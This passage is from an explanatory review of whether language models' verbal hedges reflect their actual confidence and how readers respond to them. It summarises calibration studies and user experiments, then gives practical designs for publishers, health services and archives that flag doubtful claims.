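Models might still use hedges consistently in their own way, so that a reader could learn what each phrase means. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they measured the average agreement among samples, then used it to predict the agreement for new sentences containing that hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one. The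 errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but the order of its hedges from least to most confident changed considerably between datasets. A reader who learns how much confidence "probably" signals in a model's trivia answers therefore can't safely assume that it signals the same in its medical answers.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering doesn't solve the problem, and that the result depends on how one measures the model's confidence. For QwQ-32B on a set of very difficult questions, average confidence for the same reasoning was 0.82 when measured from internal states, 0.70 by sampling and 0.61 from token probabilities. The model answered only 11% of these questions correctly, so even wording that faithfully matched any of these estimates would have sounded much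 too confident.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept this limit. They argue that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer again, so a confident model can still repeat the same wrong answer. They still prefer hedging to withholding doubtful answers, because withholding also removes many correct ones. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers when the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% when it had an AUROC of 0.85.

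### What readers do with a warning

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" may be due to chance.

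Readers also interpret hedges as ranges. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence each phrase could convey. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers gave strongly confident phrases lower values than speakers of the other six languages did, so a translated hedge may not convey the same confidence as the original.

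Whether a hedge helps depends mainly on where it appears. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model places it. Participants judged whether the model had chosen the right piece, usually without seeing the board.

With the model's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece and hedged the wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But the researchers placed those hedges knowing which moves were wrong. When they instead placed them according to the model's own stated uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at finding errors, people deferred to the hedges without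 making better decisions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI advice. Disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally didn't help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations of the system's uncertainty made no significant difference to people's confidence in their decisions or their self-reported reliance. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both with these explanations and with no explanation.

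Readers of a long answer must also decide what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that highlights doubtful words, claims and relations, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both, in varying order, on two texts by Qwen3-8B. Each person had to check five items before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

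| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. The averages for wasted checks and correct judgements are arithmetically possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so data from two people may be missing.

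People also reported less mental effort with U-Lens, but some stopped reading the unmarked text carefully. When discussing errors in unmarked sentences, one participant said "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Both displays used computed scores, and every participant saw warnings. The experiment supports ranking and explaining doubtful items, but it doesn't show whether computed scores help readers more than hedges written by the model.

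### A model reachable only through an interface

Suppose a publisher drafts biographies with a commercial model that returns only text. Asking for specific hedges in the prompt takes almost no effort, but the hedges may not appear in the right places. The publisher can also ask the model how confident it is in each claim, and compare each claim with five more biographies the model generates of the same person.

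The publisher should first test both scores on its own material. Suppose it grades 100 claims and finds 30 false. With suitable thresholds, low stated confidence flags half of the false claims and low agreement flags 60%, and each also flags 10% of the true ones. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these results:

| Flag a claim if | False claims flagged, of 30 | True claims flagged, of 70 |
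|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence is low | 15 | 7 |
| Agreement is low | 18 | 7 |
| Either is low | 24 | 13 |
| Both are low | 9 | 1 |

The "either" rule suits an editor with time to check 37 claims, while "both" is better for someone who can check only ten. In practice, the two methods will miss some of the same errors, especially stable ones, so the "either" rule will probably catch fewer than 24.

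The publisher can also turn the score into words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer with hedges that match its computed confidence. The system's developers found that a signal based on agreement among samples was the most robust, though it takes a lot of compute, and they point out that the hedges can't be better than the score they are based on. Adding a percentage beside the hedge would make it harder to misread.

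### A model one can train

A health service that runs its own open model and answers 10,000 patient questions a day would have to generate 50,000 extra answers a day to compare each answer with five samples. Training the model to write a confidence score after each sentence, as LoVeC does, shifts most of that extra computation to the training stage. Software can then hide the scores and show a caution beside any sentence that scores below a threshold.

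The service also has to choose what the model should learn. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on answers whose hedges match its own uncertainty. Nobody has to grade the answers, but the model would still confidently state errors it makes consistently, such as a wrong dose. Training on graded answers is safer for medical questions.

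After training, the service should check that the model hasn't simply become less informative, since LoGU's training removed true claims along with false ones. It could also score a few hundred answers each month by sampling. If the model states high confidence in claims that its samples disagree on, a clinician should grade those claims, and the service can use the grades in the next round of training.

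### A finished text that may not be altered

An archive can't add hedges to a signed report written with a model or delete claims from it. Any warning has to go outside the text, for example in the margin, so the archive has to use a score computed afterward rather than doubt the model expresses while writing.

If the archive knows which model wrote the report and what the prompt was, it can generate five new answers and compare each claim with them. Without that information, sampling is harder to apply. Zhou and colleagues could score the claims in their datasets only by prompting, because no model in the study had written them. The archive could also show each claim to a current model and ask how likely it is to be true, but that would measure the current model's confidence, not that of the model that wrote the report.

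The note should give the reason for the doubt. "Four of five new answers name a different birthplace" is more useful than "low confidence", because it shows the reader what to look up and isn't presented as a probability. The archive could list the notes on the most doubtful claims first, so that readers with little time can start there. The archive should also state that nobody has verified the unmarked claims.
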